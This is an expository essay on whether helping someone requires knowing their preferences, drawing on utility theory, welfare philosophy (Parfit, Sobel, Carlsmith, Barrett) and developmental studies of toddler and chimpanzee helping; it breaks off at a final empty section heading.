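# Whether Helping Someone Requires Knowing Their Preferences

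## What helping, preferences and utility functions are

To help someone is, roughly, to make her life go better or to bring her closer to one of her goals. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study helping, and they disagree about how much the helper has to know about the recipient, the person he means to benefit. Some think he must know what she prefers. Others think he only needs to know her current goal, or her needs, or hardly anything about her in particular. The disagreement matters wherever people guess how to help others, as they do with gifts, charity and medical care.

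Some kinds of help require knowing much more about a person than others. When a woman walks up to an office door with a box in both arms, a man who has never met her can help by holding the door open, knowing only that she wants to get through. A month later, he works in the same office and has thirty euros to spend on a present for her birthday. Knowing so little about her now makes it harder to choose well, because he could buy wine when she doesn't drink or a novel she has already read.

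Whether helping requires knowing a person's preferences can mean three different questions. Must the recipient have a utility function, meaning a set of numbers that represents everything she prefers? Must the helper know it? Must somebody tell him? The answers can differ. A man who has been married for thirty years may know what his wife would choose although she never told him. A guest who does not know how she would rank most things can still say that she would like tea. A person might have a utility function that nobody, including her, could write down.

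### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is someone's comparison of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". Wanting a bicycle more than a train pass is a preference, but simply wanting a bicycle is not. Someone who regards two things as equally good is indifferent between them. Economists usually describe what people rank as bundles of goods, but in the encyclopedia's example, whether a woman prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm or to build a shelter. A helper who has learned only that she prefers wood may therefore bring it when she needs bricks.

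A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that the numbers represent a person's preferences, including her preferences between gambles. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions her preferences have to meet for such numbers to exist. *VNM Theorem*, a page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives these conditions as four axioms. The axioms apply to gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result.

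- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, then some mixture of A and C, at the right odds, is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

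If all four hold, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

The birthday present example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose the colleague prefers a concert ticket to a book, and a book to a scented candle. We can assign the ticket a utility of 1 and the candle 0, though any two numbers would work as long as the ticket's is higher. To find the book's utility, we can offer her a choice between the book and a lottery that yields the ticket with probability *p* and the candle otherwise. Suppose she would take the lottery when *p* is 0.95 and the book when *p* is 0.2. By continuity, there is some probability in between at which she is indifferent. If it is 0.7, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 =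 0.7, so the book also has a utility of 0.7.

If the candle is at 20 and the ticket at 100, the book would be at 76 instead. The individual numbers therefore mean little, but the relative size of the steps stays the same. On both scales, the step from candle to book is seven-thirds as large as the step from book to ticket. Information about the relative size of these steps is *cardinal*, while *ordinal* information gives only the order, with the ticket first, then the book, then the candle.

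For the man with thirty euros the difference can be a practical one. If all three presents are in front of him, the order is enough, and he buys the ticket. But suppose he has to decide between buying the book now and queuing for a ticket that he has an even chance of getting, with nothing but candles left in the shops if he fails. The queue is worth 0.5 to his colleague and the book 0.7, so he should buy the book. Another colleague might rank the three presents in the same order and yet be indifferent at a probability of 0.1, and for her he should queue. Nobody could tell these two women apart from the order of their preferences. (Nor do the numbers show that the book would mean more to the first woman than to the second, since the 0 and the 1 were free choices in each case.)

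The word "utility" can mislead because earlier economists largely used it to mean a quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately and that social scientists should make do with the order of preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the relative sizes of utilities meaningful again, but they derived them from preferences between gambles, so a utility of 0.7 doesn't measure how pleased someone will be.

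Real people probably don't satisfy the completeness axiom, and for many purposes they don't need to. A woman who has to choose one of five objects, and knows she prefers A to the rest, doesn't have to rank the other four. Some gaps in her ranking may close if she thinks a little longer, and a helper can help close them by asking her and giving her time. Others may never close. For example, she may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and there may be no preference for a helper to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many theorists do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Following Richard Jeffrey, most require only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

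Transitivity is better supported, largely because of an argument that goes back to Frank Ramsey. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges her ten cents each time. She ends up with the stamp she came in with and thirty cents less. Critics question the argument's assumption that she will always pay for the next swap, regardless of the swaps she has already made. The argument still bears directly on helping, because the dealer gave her what she preferred at each step, yet it would be odd to say that he had helped her.

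*Stated* preferences are those a person reports, and *revealed* preferences are those an observer infers from her choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most philosophers and decision theorists now take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, so what a person prefers can differ from what she chooses. The colleague may say that she wants to read more history and open a detective novel every lunch hour. Neither settles what to buy her, because her remark might be an ambition, or politeness towards a historian at the table, and the detective novel might be the only book she had with her.

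### What makes a life go better

Even a complete utility function would not settle whether getting what it ranks highest makes the recipient better off. That depends on what welfare is, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers usually work with three accounts of welfare.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. On their view, other things, such as friendship or money, are good for a person only through the experiences they bring, so her preferences are useful but fallible evidence of what will please her.

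Preference theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. But a woman who reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water gains nothing from getting it, so most versions of the theory count only the preferences she would have if she were informed and thinking clearly.

Objective-list accounts hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Common entries are knowledge, health, friendship and achievement, and the lists usually include pleasure too.

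The accounts often agree about a particular case, which is one reason everyday helpers can ignore them. They disagree about flattery. Suppose the colleague gives a dull speech and asks how it went. A hedonist may recommend false praise, provided she never finds out. A preference theorist's answer depends on whether she wants the truth more than the comfort. If the objective list includes knowledge, false praise harms her in one respect even when comfort is all she wanted.

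### When an act counts as help

Philosophers have written a good deal about whether people have a duty to help, but much less about what helping is. Raimo Tuomela gave one of the few definitions, treating help as a form of cooperation. On his definition, the helper intends to contribute to a goal that the recipient has acquired autonomously, the helper carries out that intention, and the recipient accepts this. The autonomy condition is meant to exclude a bully who forces a goal on someone and then "helps" her reach it. Tuomela thought the whole definition was too strong.

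Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, drop the acceptance. Help is one-sided in their view, because a person can receive it without knowing of it or even while unwilling, and what triggers it is that she is trying to do something. Their definition of successful help has two parts. The helper *a* brings it about that, if the recipient *b* tries to achieve some result φ, then φ comes about; and *b* does try. In their notation, where E stands for bringing something about and A for attempting it:

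E<sub>a</sub>(A<sub>b</sub>φ → φ) ∧ A<sub>b</sub>φ

The helper controls the conditional in the brackets. One example comes from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to use a spoon. Elgesem watched, ready to put the food into the boy's mouth if the spoon missed. On this definition, Elgesem was helping throughout the meal, even when the boy managed alone, because he had made sure that the boy would eat if he tried.

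Helping someone does not seem to require that they accept the help. A man who holds a door for a woman carrying a box has helped her even if she doesn't notice who is holding it. Whether she accepts may well determine whether he had a right to help her, but that is a separate question.

The condition that the person being helped must be trying to do something is less convincing. Bottazzi and Troquard's own opening examples of help include resuscitating someone who has had a heart attack, and an unconscious person is not trying to do anything. The colleague is not trying to obtain a birthday present either, so their definition fits the door example much better than the gift example. The definition is also broad enough to count a footballer who accidentally deflects the ball into his own net as having helped the opposing striker. If that is help, then helping requires no knowledge of preferences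 or of anything else. The remaining question is what a person needs to know to help someone deliberately and succeed by more than luck.

The definition in *Helping Others in Interaction* (Salice and Satne, 2020) suits that purpose better. It says that a helper contributes to the recipient's goal and predicts that she will benefit. Requiring the prediction rules out the unlucky defender. But the definition combines goal and benefit, and a person's goal may be bad for her. The prediction can also be wrong. Bottazzi and Troquard describe a television commercial in which a jogger stretches at the edge of a cliff with his hands against his parked car. A passing driver thinks he is pushing it, stops to help, and shoves the car over the edge. They see an aspect of helping behaviour in this.

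Help can also succeed to different degrees. A helper makes someone better off if she ends up better off than she would otherwise have been. Doing the best possible thing for her is a higher standard, which requires choosing the act that benefits her most out of everything the helper could have done. The man at the door helped, even though he could have carried the box upstairs or sent for a trolley.

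Finding the best way to help someone takes more information than finding a way that helps. Suppose there are five possible presents and the recipient's preferences determine what is good for her. The helper needs only one comparison to know that the book would be better than no present. To find the best of the five, he needs four comparisons, provided her preferences are transitive. He compares two presents, keeps the one she prefers, and compares it with the next until he has considered all five. He doesn't need her full ranking. If the results are uncertain, as with the queue for the ticket, he may also need cardinal information.

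### "Post Your Utility Function"

In June 2009, LessWrong users argued about utility functions under a post called "Post Your Utility Function". The poster had noticed that writers on ethics and economics often assume people have utility functions precise enough to equate one chance of X with another chance of Y, and had tried to produce one. The poster listed things they wanted, gave them points, and tested the points by asking "If I had X, would I take Y instead?" and then the reverse, but very often the answer to both questions was no.

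Refusing both trades might mean indifference. But someone who is indifferent between X and Y should switch as soon as the offer improves. The poster tested this by comparing several Xs with one Y, and usually concluded that the things were incomparable. That looks like a failure of completeness, although reluctance to give up what one already has could produce some of the same refusals. The poster could compare similar wants reasonably well, but had trouble comparing wants from different areas of life. The poster settled on some vague numbers anyway, checked them two months later, and judged them completely wrong. The poster thought utility functions might be a bad match for human preferences.

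Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and a writer on artificial intelligence, conceded that utility functions might describe people poorly. In prescriptive terms, though, he asked, "how do you 'help' someone without a utility function?" The question is important for a helper who wants to do the best possible thing for someone when the results are uncertain, because he has to weigh the size of each possible benefit against its probability, but it is much less important for the man at the door. Those who replied suggested, among other things, that a few consistent preferences are enough, that one can help by offering another option, that one should wait until the person has picked a specific goal, and that people's desires may not determine their welfare.

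Some users still doubted the premise. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a later post on the forum, granted that one could in principle model a person's preferences with an enormously complex function, but questioned whether that was the most useful model. Another user took up Yudkowsky's question directly in May 2011, in *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*. The post advised readers to compare whole histories of the world by asking which of two would be better news, then move on to uncertain outcomes, and finally check their answers against the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The author thought past decisions were the wrong place to look, because people may never have been getting what they wanted. The post ended with the author's own utility function, a sum, given without numbers, of things the author valued. These included other people's lives,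 happiness and freedom of choice, with a large penalty for human extinction and extra weight for the author and those close by.

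## The view that helping means giving people what they prefer

One answer to Yudkowsky's question is that a helper should bring about whatever the recipient ranks highest. Those who give this answer usually mean her informed preferences, not what she wants at the moment, since she may be reaching for bleach without knowing it. On this view, an act helps her to the extent that it satisfies those preferences, whether or not it makes her happier or healthier. Kant similarly wrote that a helper should go by the recipient's own concept of happiness.

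Many people have preferences about things far beyond their own lives. In the 2011 post on utility functions, the writer put a large penalty on human extinction. On this view, a friend who wanted to help the writer and had a free evening might do best to spend it working to reduce the risk of extinction, although most people would first think of a personal favor such as cooking dinner.

### The argument from unwanted benefits

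The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case for this view in an essay on benevolence. In one of his examples, a helper can either send him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity will one day create a Utopia. Carlsmith asks for the higher chance of Utopia, even though he would never see it. He would be very angry to get the cruise instead, particularly if the helper had chosen it for his sake.

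In another of his cases, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give five units of pleasure to each of them or nine to Sally alone. A helper who thinks that welfare consists in pleasure will choose the equal shares, because they add up to ten. But Sally and Bob both want Sally to have the nine, and would still want this after thinking it over, so only the helper prefers the result.

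In a more familiar case, Little Billy wants an Xbox much more than a guide to wildflowers, and his grandmother buys him the guide. He would rather have it than nothing, so she hasn't made him worse off. But they disagree about what he should have, and she gets to decide because she has the money.

These recipients complain that the helper chose from their wish list by his own ranking instead of theirs, not that he harmed them. Normally he might answer that he knew something they didn't, as he would if he took away the bleach. He can't say that here, at least to the adults, because Carlsmith stipulates that they would disagree with him even if fully informed. It is hard to explain his choice except by saying that he wanted them to have it, and this is the best argument for the view.

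Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, describes a diner who orders a salad. The waiter asks what the diner would want if health didn't matter, hears that it would be ice cream, and brings ice cream. He has satisfied a real preference, but not one that the diner wanted him to act on. Sobel thinks a helper who promotes only a person's welfare can make the same mistake, and calls this "an odd sense of acting for my sake" when the result is contrary to what the person rationally wants.

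Carlsmith also puts the argument as a golden-rule test. If a helper goes by pleasure, an objective list, or only the self-interested part of someone's preferences, the person he is helping will sometimes predictably wish he had done something else, and he would feel the same in her place. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* makes a similar argument. Its author would ultimately want their own preferences satisfied, which doesn't always mean having more happiness, and concludes that the nicest way to treat other people is to satisfy their preferences too.

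The test depends on how one reads the golden rule. If Billy's grandmother loves wildflowers, she has given him what she would like to receive. To find fault with her, we have to describe the treatment more generally and say that she should go by his preferences because she would want others to go by hers. But someone who sincerely wanted others to do what was good for her, whatever she wished, could treat them the same way without breaking the rule. Tapper argues in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?* that the rule has no special value in explaining when benevolence is appropriate. It doesn't seem to settle what benevolence consists in either, so the argument has to rest mostly on the examples.

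Carlsmith thinks they are most troubling for people who deny that there are objective values. Suppose it is an objective fact that learning about wildflowers is good for Billy. His grandmother may then be paternalistic, but she is right about what is good for him, though she still has to explain how she knows it. A subjectivist, who thinks that what people have reason to pursue depends on their own values, can't say this. On his view, nothing makes pleasure or knowledge good for Billy independently of anyone's attitudes, so he has to decide for himself what to count as a benefit. Carlsmith compares such a helper to Johnny Appleseed, an American famous for planting apple trees. Carlsmith's Appleseed gives apple trees even to farmers who would rather have cherry trees, because he likes apple trees.

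### Wishes about other people

If all of a person's preferences count, so do the many that have little to do with her. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If a person's life goes better whenever she gets what she wants, then the recovery made Parfit's life go better, and anyone who cured the stranger also helped Parfit. Parfit finds this implausible. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that satisfying the wish doesn't seem to benefit someone even if she hears about the recovery.

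Philosophers call this the scope problem. Counting every preference towards welfare also makes self-sacrifice impossible. Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. A woman who picks the forest seems to sacrifice something. But if her welfare consists in getting whatever she prefers overall, saving the forest was better for her, so she sacrificed nothing.

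One solution is to count only her preferences about her own life, a view Parfit considers and calls the Success Theory. He imagines an exile who wants his children to do well and will never hear from them again. On the Success Theory, it isn't bad for him if an avalanche kills one of them. But it is bad for him if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't.

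It is hard to say exactly which preferences are about one's own life. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that logically could not happen unless the person existed at the time. But a woman can't do her duty without existing, so doing it would count as good for her whenever she wanted to do it, even if it required sacrifice. Sobel and Barrett reject the proposal for this reason.

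Barrett's own solution is that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it *for her own sake*. Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying that a person A desires *x* with strength *s*. Barrett adds a target *t*, the one for whose sake A desires it:

D(A, *x*, *s*, *t*)

A father who wants his daughter to win an award may want it for her sake or for his own. The person, the thing desired and the strength of the desire can all be the same, so something else must explain the difference. Barrett takes a desire's target, the person for whose sake something is wanted, to be a basic psychological fact about the desire. Someone who hopes that a stranger will recover presumably hopes so for the stranger's sake, which is why the recovery doesn't benefit the person hoping. But parents often want their children to do well for the children's sake, and the parents still seem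 to benefit when it happens.

Someone might want the stranger cured for her own sake. Barrett replies that if she had felt a deep connection with him, the cure might well benefit her, as a husband's recovery would. Without some explanation like this, her desire is merely bizarre, and is one of the pointless desires that any preference theory has to deal with.

Barrett argues that someone can want a thing for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for her. A parent can want a villainous son to become virtuous, for the son's sake, while admitting that virtue would make him worse off. A critic who thought the two kinds of wanting were the same might also suspect that the view is circular.

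The solution handles the examples well, but it makes the helper's job harder. A utility function shows that a woman ranks the forest above her career, and by how much, but not for whose sake. Two women could have the same utility function and make the same choices, yet only one would benefit if somebody saved the forest. A helper who knew everything about a woman's preferences except their targets would still not know what was good for her.

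Perhaps the helper needn't confine himself to what is good for the person he helps. Schmidtz says in *Reasons for Altruism* that welfare is a matter of serving people's interests rather than satisfying their preferences. Sobel accepts a similar separation and asks why others should attend only to her welfare when she may care more about the forest. Sobel would let her decide, once informed, what others promote on her behalf. She might choose her welfare, the forest, or only her basic needs.

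This seems right for helping in general. People often say "do it for me" about things that won't benefit them, and a volunteer who plants trees for a woman's campaign has helped her even if she doesn't benefit. The scope problem is a strong objection to the claim that welfare consists in getting whatever one prefers, but a much weaker one to the claim that giving people what they prefer is a way of helping them.

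### Preferences that seem not worth satisfying

Carlsmith rejects the view, though not because of the scope problem. He is willing to satisfy many odd preferences. If a man desperately wanted a distant box, which he would never see, to contain an even number of tennis balls, Carlsmith would be happy to add a ball. Nor is he much troubled by John Rawls's example of a man whose great wish is to count blades of grass.

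Carlsmith changes his mind when he imagines an impartial helper who tries to satisfy everyone's preferences at once. Such a helper would have to decide who counts as having preferences. His example is Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. If Clippy were conscious and longed for paperclips, he would gladly make her a few. If she were an unconscious factory running clever software, he would feel much less sympathy, though he finds it hard to say why a preference should need consciousness to count. Merely possible people are a further difficulty, because someone who will never exist could still have preferences about a world without her.

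He worries more about the number of beings whose preferences would count. If there were enough Clippies in distant star systems, the impartial helper would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving human lives. If a machine kept producing AI systems with randomly selected goals, the helper would spend his days working for them. And if enough sadists across the universe wanted one person to suffer, their preferences could outweigh the victim's, even if the suffering took place in a patch of desert that none of them would ever see.

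Carlsmith prefers to admit that helping people involves imposing one's own will on them to some extent. But he thinks helpers shouldn't give people things they don't want, and that if someone doesn't want what a helper has to offer, the helper can turn to others who do. He would also lean heavily towards helping people on their own terms, so he would give Billy the Xbox.

His examples are evidence against a moral theory on which we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, but they are weaker evidence about what helping is. A man who drives the getaway car helps the robbers, even though he shouldn't. Similarly, one can grant that the sadists would be getting help and still refuse to give it. T. M. Scanlon's objection that a strong preference need not create a strong claim on others is also about what we owe people.

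Parfit gives a stronger counterexample. A would-be benefactor injects a woman with an addictive drug. She then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he gives her as much of the drug as she needs. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If we add up her satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones, the satisfied desires for the drug soon outweigh her wish not to be an addict, so he has made her life go better. That can't be right, because he created the desire he is satisfying.

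Parfit's remedy is to count only *global* preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. She would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted she would prefer to stop. These are her only relevant global preferences, and they count against the injections. The remedy also affects how a helper should learn what she wants. If he watched her for a month, he would see her take the drug every morning, but he might never see her do anything that revealed her preference about her life as a whole.

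### What the helper has to find out

The view doesn't imply that a helper must know the recipient's preferences. If someone buys a colleague a concert ticket on a hunch, and it is what she would prefer, then her preference makes it the right gift even though the giver didn't know about it.

The point came up in an online discussion about how to combine different people's utilities, which began with a LessWrong post that Habryka (2020) had recommended in *Comparing Utilities*. One reader objected that he had no access to other people's actual preferences. The post's author replied that a person can coherently try to respect others' preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and treat perfect respect for them as an ideal to approximate. The reply seems correct. A doctor can try to cure an infection before the laboratory has identified it, and whether he succeeds depends on the bacteria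 rather than on his knowledge of them.

Still, without any evidence he would be relying on luck. Instead of evidence, the reader who objected used his own view of what other people *should* prefer, which was often close enough to their real preferences for him to pass as an altruist. The same is probably true of Billy's grandmother.

How much a helper needs to learn depends on what he is trying to do. To choose between two gifts, he only needs to know which one the recipient prefers.

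When a choice is a gamble, the helper needs to know more than how the other person ranks the outcomes. In the concert ticket example, queuing gives the man in the office an even chance of getting his colleague the ticket or the candle. If the ticket's utility for her is 1 and the candle's is 0, queuing has an expected utility of 0.5. He should therefore buy the book if its utility for her is 0.9 and queue if it is 0.2, even though she ranks the three presents the same way in both cases.

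He only needs to know whether the book's utility is above or below 0.5, though, and he can find out by asking whether she would rather have the book or let a coin toss decide between the other two. If his chance of getting the ticket were *p* instead of one half, he should buy the book whenever its utility was greater than *p*. So the cardinal information he needs for this choice is just one more preference, between a sure thing and a gamble.

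A high utility for the book may partly reflect a dislike of taking chances, and economists have long disagreed about whether such numbers mean anything when no gamble is involved. *Expected utility* (2002) cites Leonard Savage's warning against confusing them with the older notion of utility, which had nothing to do with risk, and Kenneth Arrow's description of cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". The man choosing the present can ignore this dispute because he is deciding whether to gamble on his colleague's behalf, and her attitude to gambling is among the preferences he wants to respect.

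The dispute matters more to someone who has to divide help between several people according to how much each would gain. Suppose the man in the office has one spare concert ticket and two colleagues who would like it. On one scale, the ticket would raise the first colleague's utility from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if we multiply all of the second colleague's numbers by ten, they represent her preferences just as well, and now she gains 3 while the first gains 0.7. He can't work out which scale to use from their preferences, so even if he knew both utility functions completely, he would still need some way to compare one person's welfare with another's.

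The post that Habryka recommended describes several ways of setting the scales. One assigns 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to their worst. This treats a person who cares mildly about the result like one who cares intensely. It also gives people a reason to lie, because someone who would be fairly happy with her second choice may do better by reporting that it is worthless.

A helper can sometimes avoid comparing one person's gains with another's. If an option is better for somebody and no worse for anyone else, he can choose it without knowing how large the gain is, and he can always draw lots. But a donor who refused to make any comparison between people could not say whether to support a charity that saves a few lives in Argentina or one that saves many in Brazil. Some organisations survey aid recipients to find out how they weigh different benefits, though comparing their answers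 still requires a common scale.

Even with a common scale, a helper can go wrong by asking the wrong question. Sobel discusses an example in which Iago wants a whole cake and Desdemona wants to share it equally, purely because she thinks that would be fair. A helper who splits the difference between their wishes will give Iago three quarters. If Desdemona accepts this as the fair outcome and the helper splits the difference again, her share falls to an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing. She honestly told the helper how she would divide the cake, but the helper needed to know how much she wanted for herself, fairness aside. If asked that, she would presumably have said she wanted all of it.

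## The view that the goal at hand is enough

One user who replied to Yudkowsky in the 2009 exchange liked to wait until someone had picked a specific, short-term goal, and then decide whether to help and how much. This approach did not use utility functions.

According to this view, a helper needs to know very little. Suppose a woman with an armful of books is trying to open a cupboard. To help her, a man standing nearby needs to know what she is trying to do, what is stopping her, and how to get round it. He doesn't need to know why she wants the cupboard open, because he would open it whether she was tidying up or looking for her glasses. He also doesn't need to know how much this matters to her compared with everything else she could be doing. She made that comparison herself when she went to the cupboard, and he can rely on her choice without knowing how she made it.

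He can also ignore any gaps in her preferences, as long as she is clear that she wants the door open. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), who study how infants understand helping, similarly say that the helper's goal is to realise the goal of the person he helps. The drawback is that he adopts her mistakes along with her goal. If the books belong in another room, he has helped her put them in the wrong place.

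### Reading a goal from behaviour

The woman may not say what she wants, so the man has to work it out from what she does. Suppose he sees her bump against the cupboard door twice. Beforehand, he thought there was a probability of 0.6 that she wanted it open and 0.4 that she was only passing. If she wants it open and has no free hand, he puts the probability of two bumps at 0.5. If she is only passing, he puts it at 0.02, since people rarely walk into the same cupboard twice. Bayes' rule tells him how probable each explanation is now:

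P(wants it open | bumps) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.3 / 0.308 ≈ 0.97

His starting estimate matters less than one might expect. The bumps are 25 times as likely if she wants the door open as they are if she is passing, so even if he had started with a probability of 0.1 that she wants it open, he would have ended at about 0.74.

But the rule only compares the explanations he has thought of. She might want to put the books *on top of* the cupboard, and knock against the doors as she lifts them. Suppose he divides his original 0.6 into 0.5 for wanting the door open and 0.1 for wanting to reach the top, and thinks the bumps are equally likely with either goal. The probability that she wants the door open is then only 0.81. Now suppose she raises the books above her shoulders. He might give this a probability of 0.6 if she is aiming for the top and 0.02 otherwise, in which case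 the probability that she is aiming for the top rises to about 0.85. He should then take some of the books from her rather than open the door.

The method assumes that people generally act in ways that get them what they want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) notes that computer scientists rely on the same assumption when they design systems to infer people's values from their behaviour. An observer also needs prior probabilities, which he can often get without watching the person first. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health and other things he presumably values. Similarly, the man at the cupboard can know a good deal about why people carry books to cupboards even if he knows nothing else about this woman.

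### What toddlers and chimpanzees can do

Psychologists have tried almost the same scene on toddlers. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) showed 24 children aged 18 months ten situations in which a man they had just met was having trouble. In one, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet but bumped into its closed doors. In another, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it.

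Each task had a control version that looked similar but gave no sign of a problem. In one, the man bumped into the cabinet while trying to lift the magazines on top of it, and in another he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Each child saw five tasks in the problem version and the other five in the control version, so the researchers could compare 12 children with 12 others on every task.

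In six of the ten tasks, including the cabinet and the marker, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than in the controls, which makes it hard to argue that they just liked opening cabinets or picking things up. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once. Perhaps the most difficult task required them to see what the man wanted and ignore how he was trying to get it. He had dropped a spoon through a small hole in a box and was trying to reach in after it, and the children retrieved it through a flap on the side that he didn't know about.

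The children also needed very little prompting. For the first ten seconds the man looked only at the object. He then began to glance at the child as well, and after twenty seconds he named his problem, with a remark such as "My marker!" But 84 per cent of the help came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at the child. He never asked for help, and the children got no reward or praise.

Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees, aged three to four and a half. All three fetched objects that their caretaker was reaching for. Alex did so five times when the caretaker needed the object and never in the control version. The counts were nine and zero for Annet, and ten and three for Alexandra. The chimpanzees didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem, even in two further tasks designed to make the problem more obvious. Warneken and Tomasello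 suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the way to help unusually easy to understand.

Three animals helping a familiar caretaker are weak evidence, but later studies support the result. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human about as much as toddlers did. Chimpanzees also released a chain to let another chimpanzee through a door to food. *The Development of Altruistic Behavior* (Warneken, 2013) describes experiments by other researchers in which the recipient's behaviour made a large difference. In one, chimpanzees passed a neighbour a tool it needed to get food, but they rarely did so unless they had seen the neighbour trying to reach the tool. They could apparently help with a goal they saw another chimpanzee pursuing, but rarely anticipated one.

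Helping with someone's feelings is harder than picking up a dropped marker. Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010), in *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, tested 65 children aged 18 or 30 months with an adult whose cues grew increasingly explicit. Both age groups readily helped her to complete an action, but they needed more explicit cues to help with her emotions or to give up something of their own. Reluctance to give things up may explain part of this, since a child can understand what somebody wants and still prefer to keep it. But emotional help also requires different information, since a helper can see what to do about a dropped marker but can't tell from a sad face what would cheer the person up.

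Drummond, Paul and colleagues (2014), in *Here, there and everywhere*, found some further evidence that the two kinds of help draw on different knowledge. They observed 38 toddlers and their parents reading and playing together. Parents' talk about feelings and thoughts was related to how their children helped someone in distress, but not to how they helped with practical tasks. The sample was small, and the study can't show that the talk affected how the children helped. Brazzelli, Pepe and Grazzani (2022), in *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, tested 127 two-year-olds and found that understanding emotions, understanding minds and knowing more language each contributed separately to kind behaviour. However, their tests mixed practical help with sharing and comforting, so we can't tell from them how much understanding a child needs to help by picking up a toy.

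### When the goal leaves something open

A helper can know someone's goal and still not know enough to help her with it. *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) describes an experiment with children of 14 and 18 months. A woman sat behind a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, tasted both, and showed delight at one and disgust at the other. Then she held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" She obviously wanted food, but neither her hand nor her words indicated which. To give her the food she liked, a child had to remember her earlier reaction.

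Nearly all the children preferred the crackers, so the most informative cases are those where the woman preferred broccoli. In those cases, 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds who gave her anything gave her broccoli, while 87 per cent of the 14-month-olds gave her crackers. The younger children seem to have assumed that she wanted what they wanted, much as Billy's grandmother may have done with the wildflower guide.

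But the result for the younger group rests on very few children. Sixty-eight per cent of the 14-month-olds never responded to the request, and the percentages imply that only eight of them gave the woman anything when she preferred broccoli. Seven of those eight chose crackers. Even among the 18-month-olds, the ability looks new. When the woman wanted broccoli, the younger half of the group gave her the wrong food 50 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the older half.

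A helper in this position needs to know only which of two foods she prefers. A defender of the view can probably accommodate this by describing her goal more precisely, as getting some broccoli. But the helper can't always infer this more precise goal from what she is doing at the moment, and may have to know something about her tastes.

A helper also needs to know more than the goal when two people share it. In *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, Paulus (2019) had two experimenters sit at xylophones and reach for the same drumstick, which fell to the floor. One had several other drumsticks within reach and the other had none. The experimenters looked equally disappointed. Paulus used six such tasks with 101 children, half about a year and a half old and half about three and a half.

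The older children favoured the experimenter in need, helping that person 88 times and the other 62 times across all six tasks. The younger children showed no significant preference, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because only 20 of them helped anyone. Paulus thinks children only gradually come to help in response to other people's needs, and that the toddlers in the 2006 study may have been responding to the man's interest in the object. This doesn't count against the view that the goal is enough, because interest in an object reveals a goal. But if a child has one drumstick and two people reach for it, the child can't use their goals to decide whom to help.

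The youngest children may also not mean to benefit anyone. They may simply enjoy joining in, or like to see an action completed. Paulus mentions reports of toddlers who put the laundry into a box and soon take it out again. In *Happily Unhelpful*, Hammond and Brownell (2018) surveyed more than 500 families with children aged one to four, and most parents reported that their children's help around the house was sometimes unhelpful. On Salice and Satne's definition, a helper must predict that the other person will benefit, and a child who opens a cabinet for fun makes no such prediction. The experiments therefore show how little someone has to know to do something helpful, but they are less informative about what a toddler has in mind.

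### Requests that defeat their own purpose

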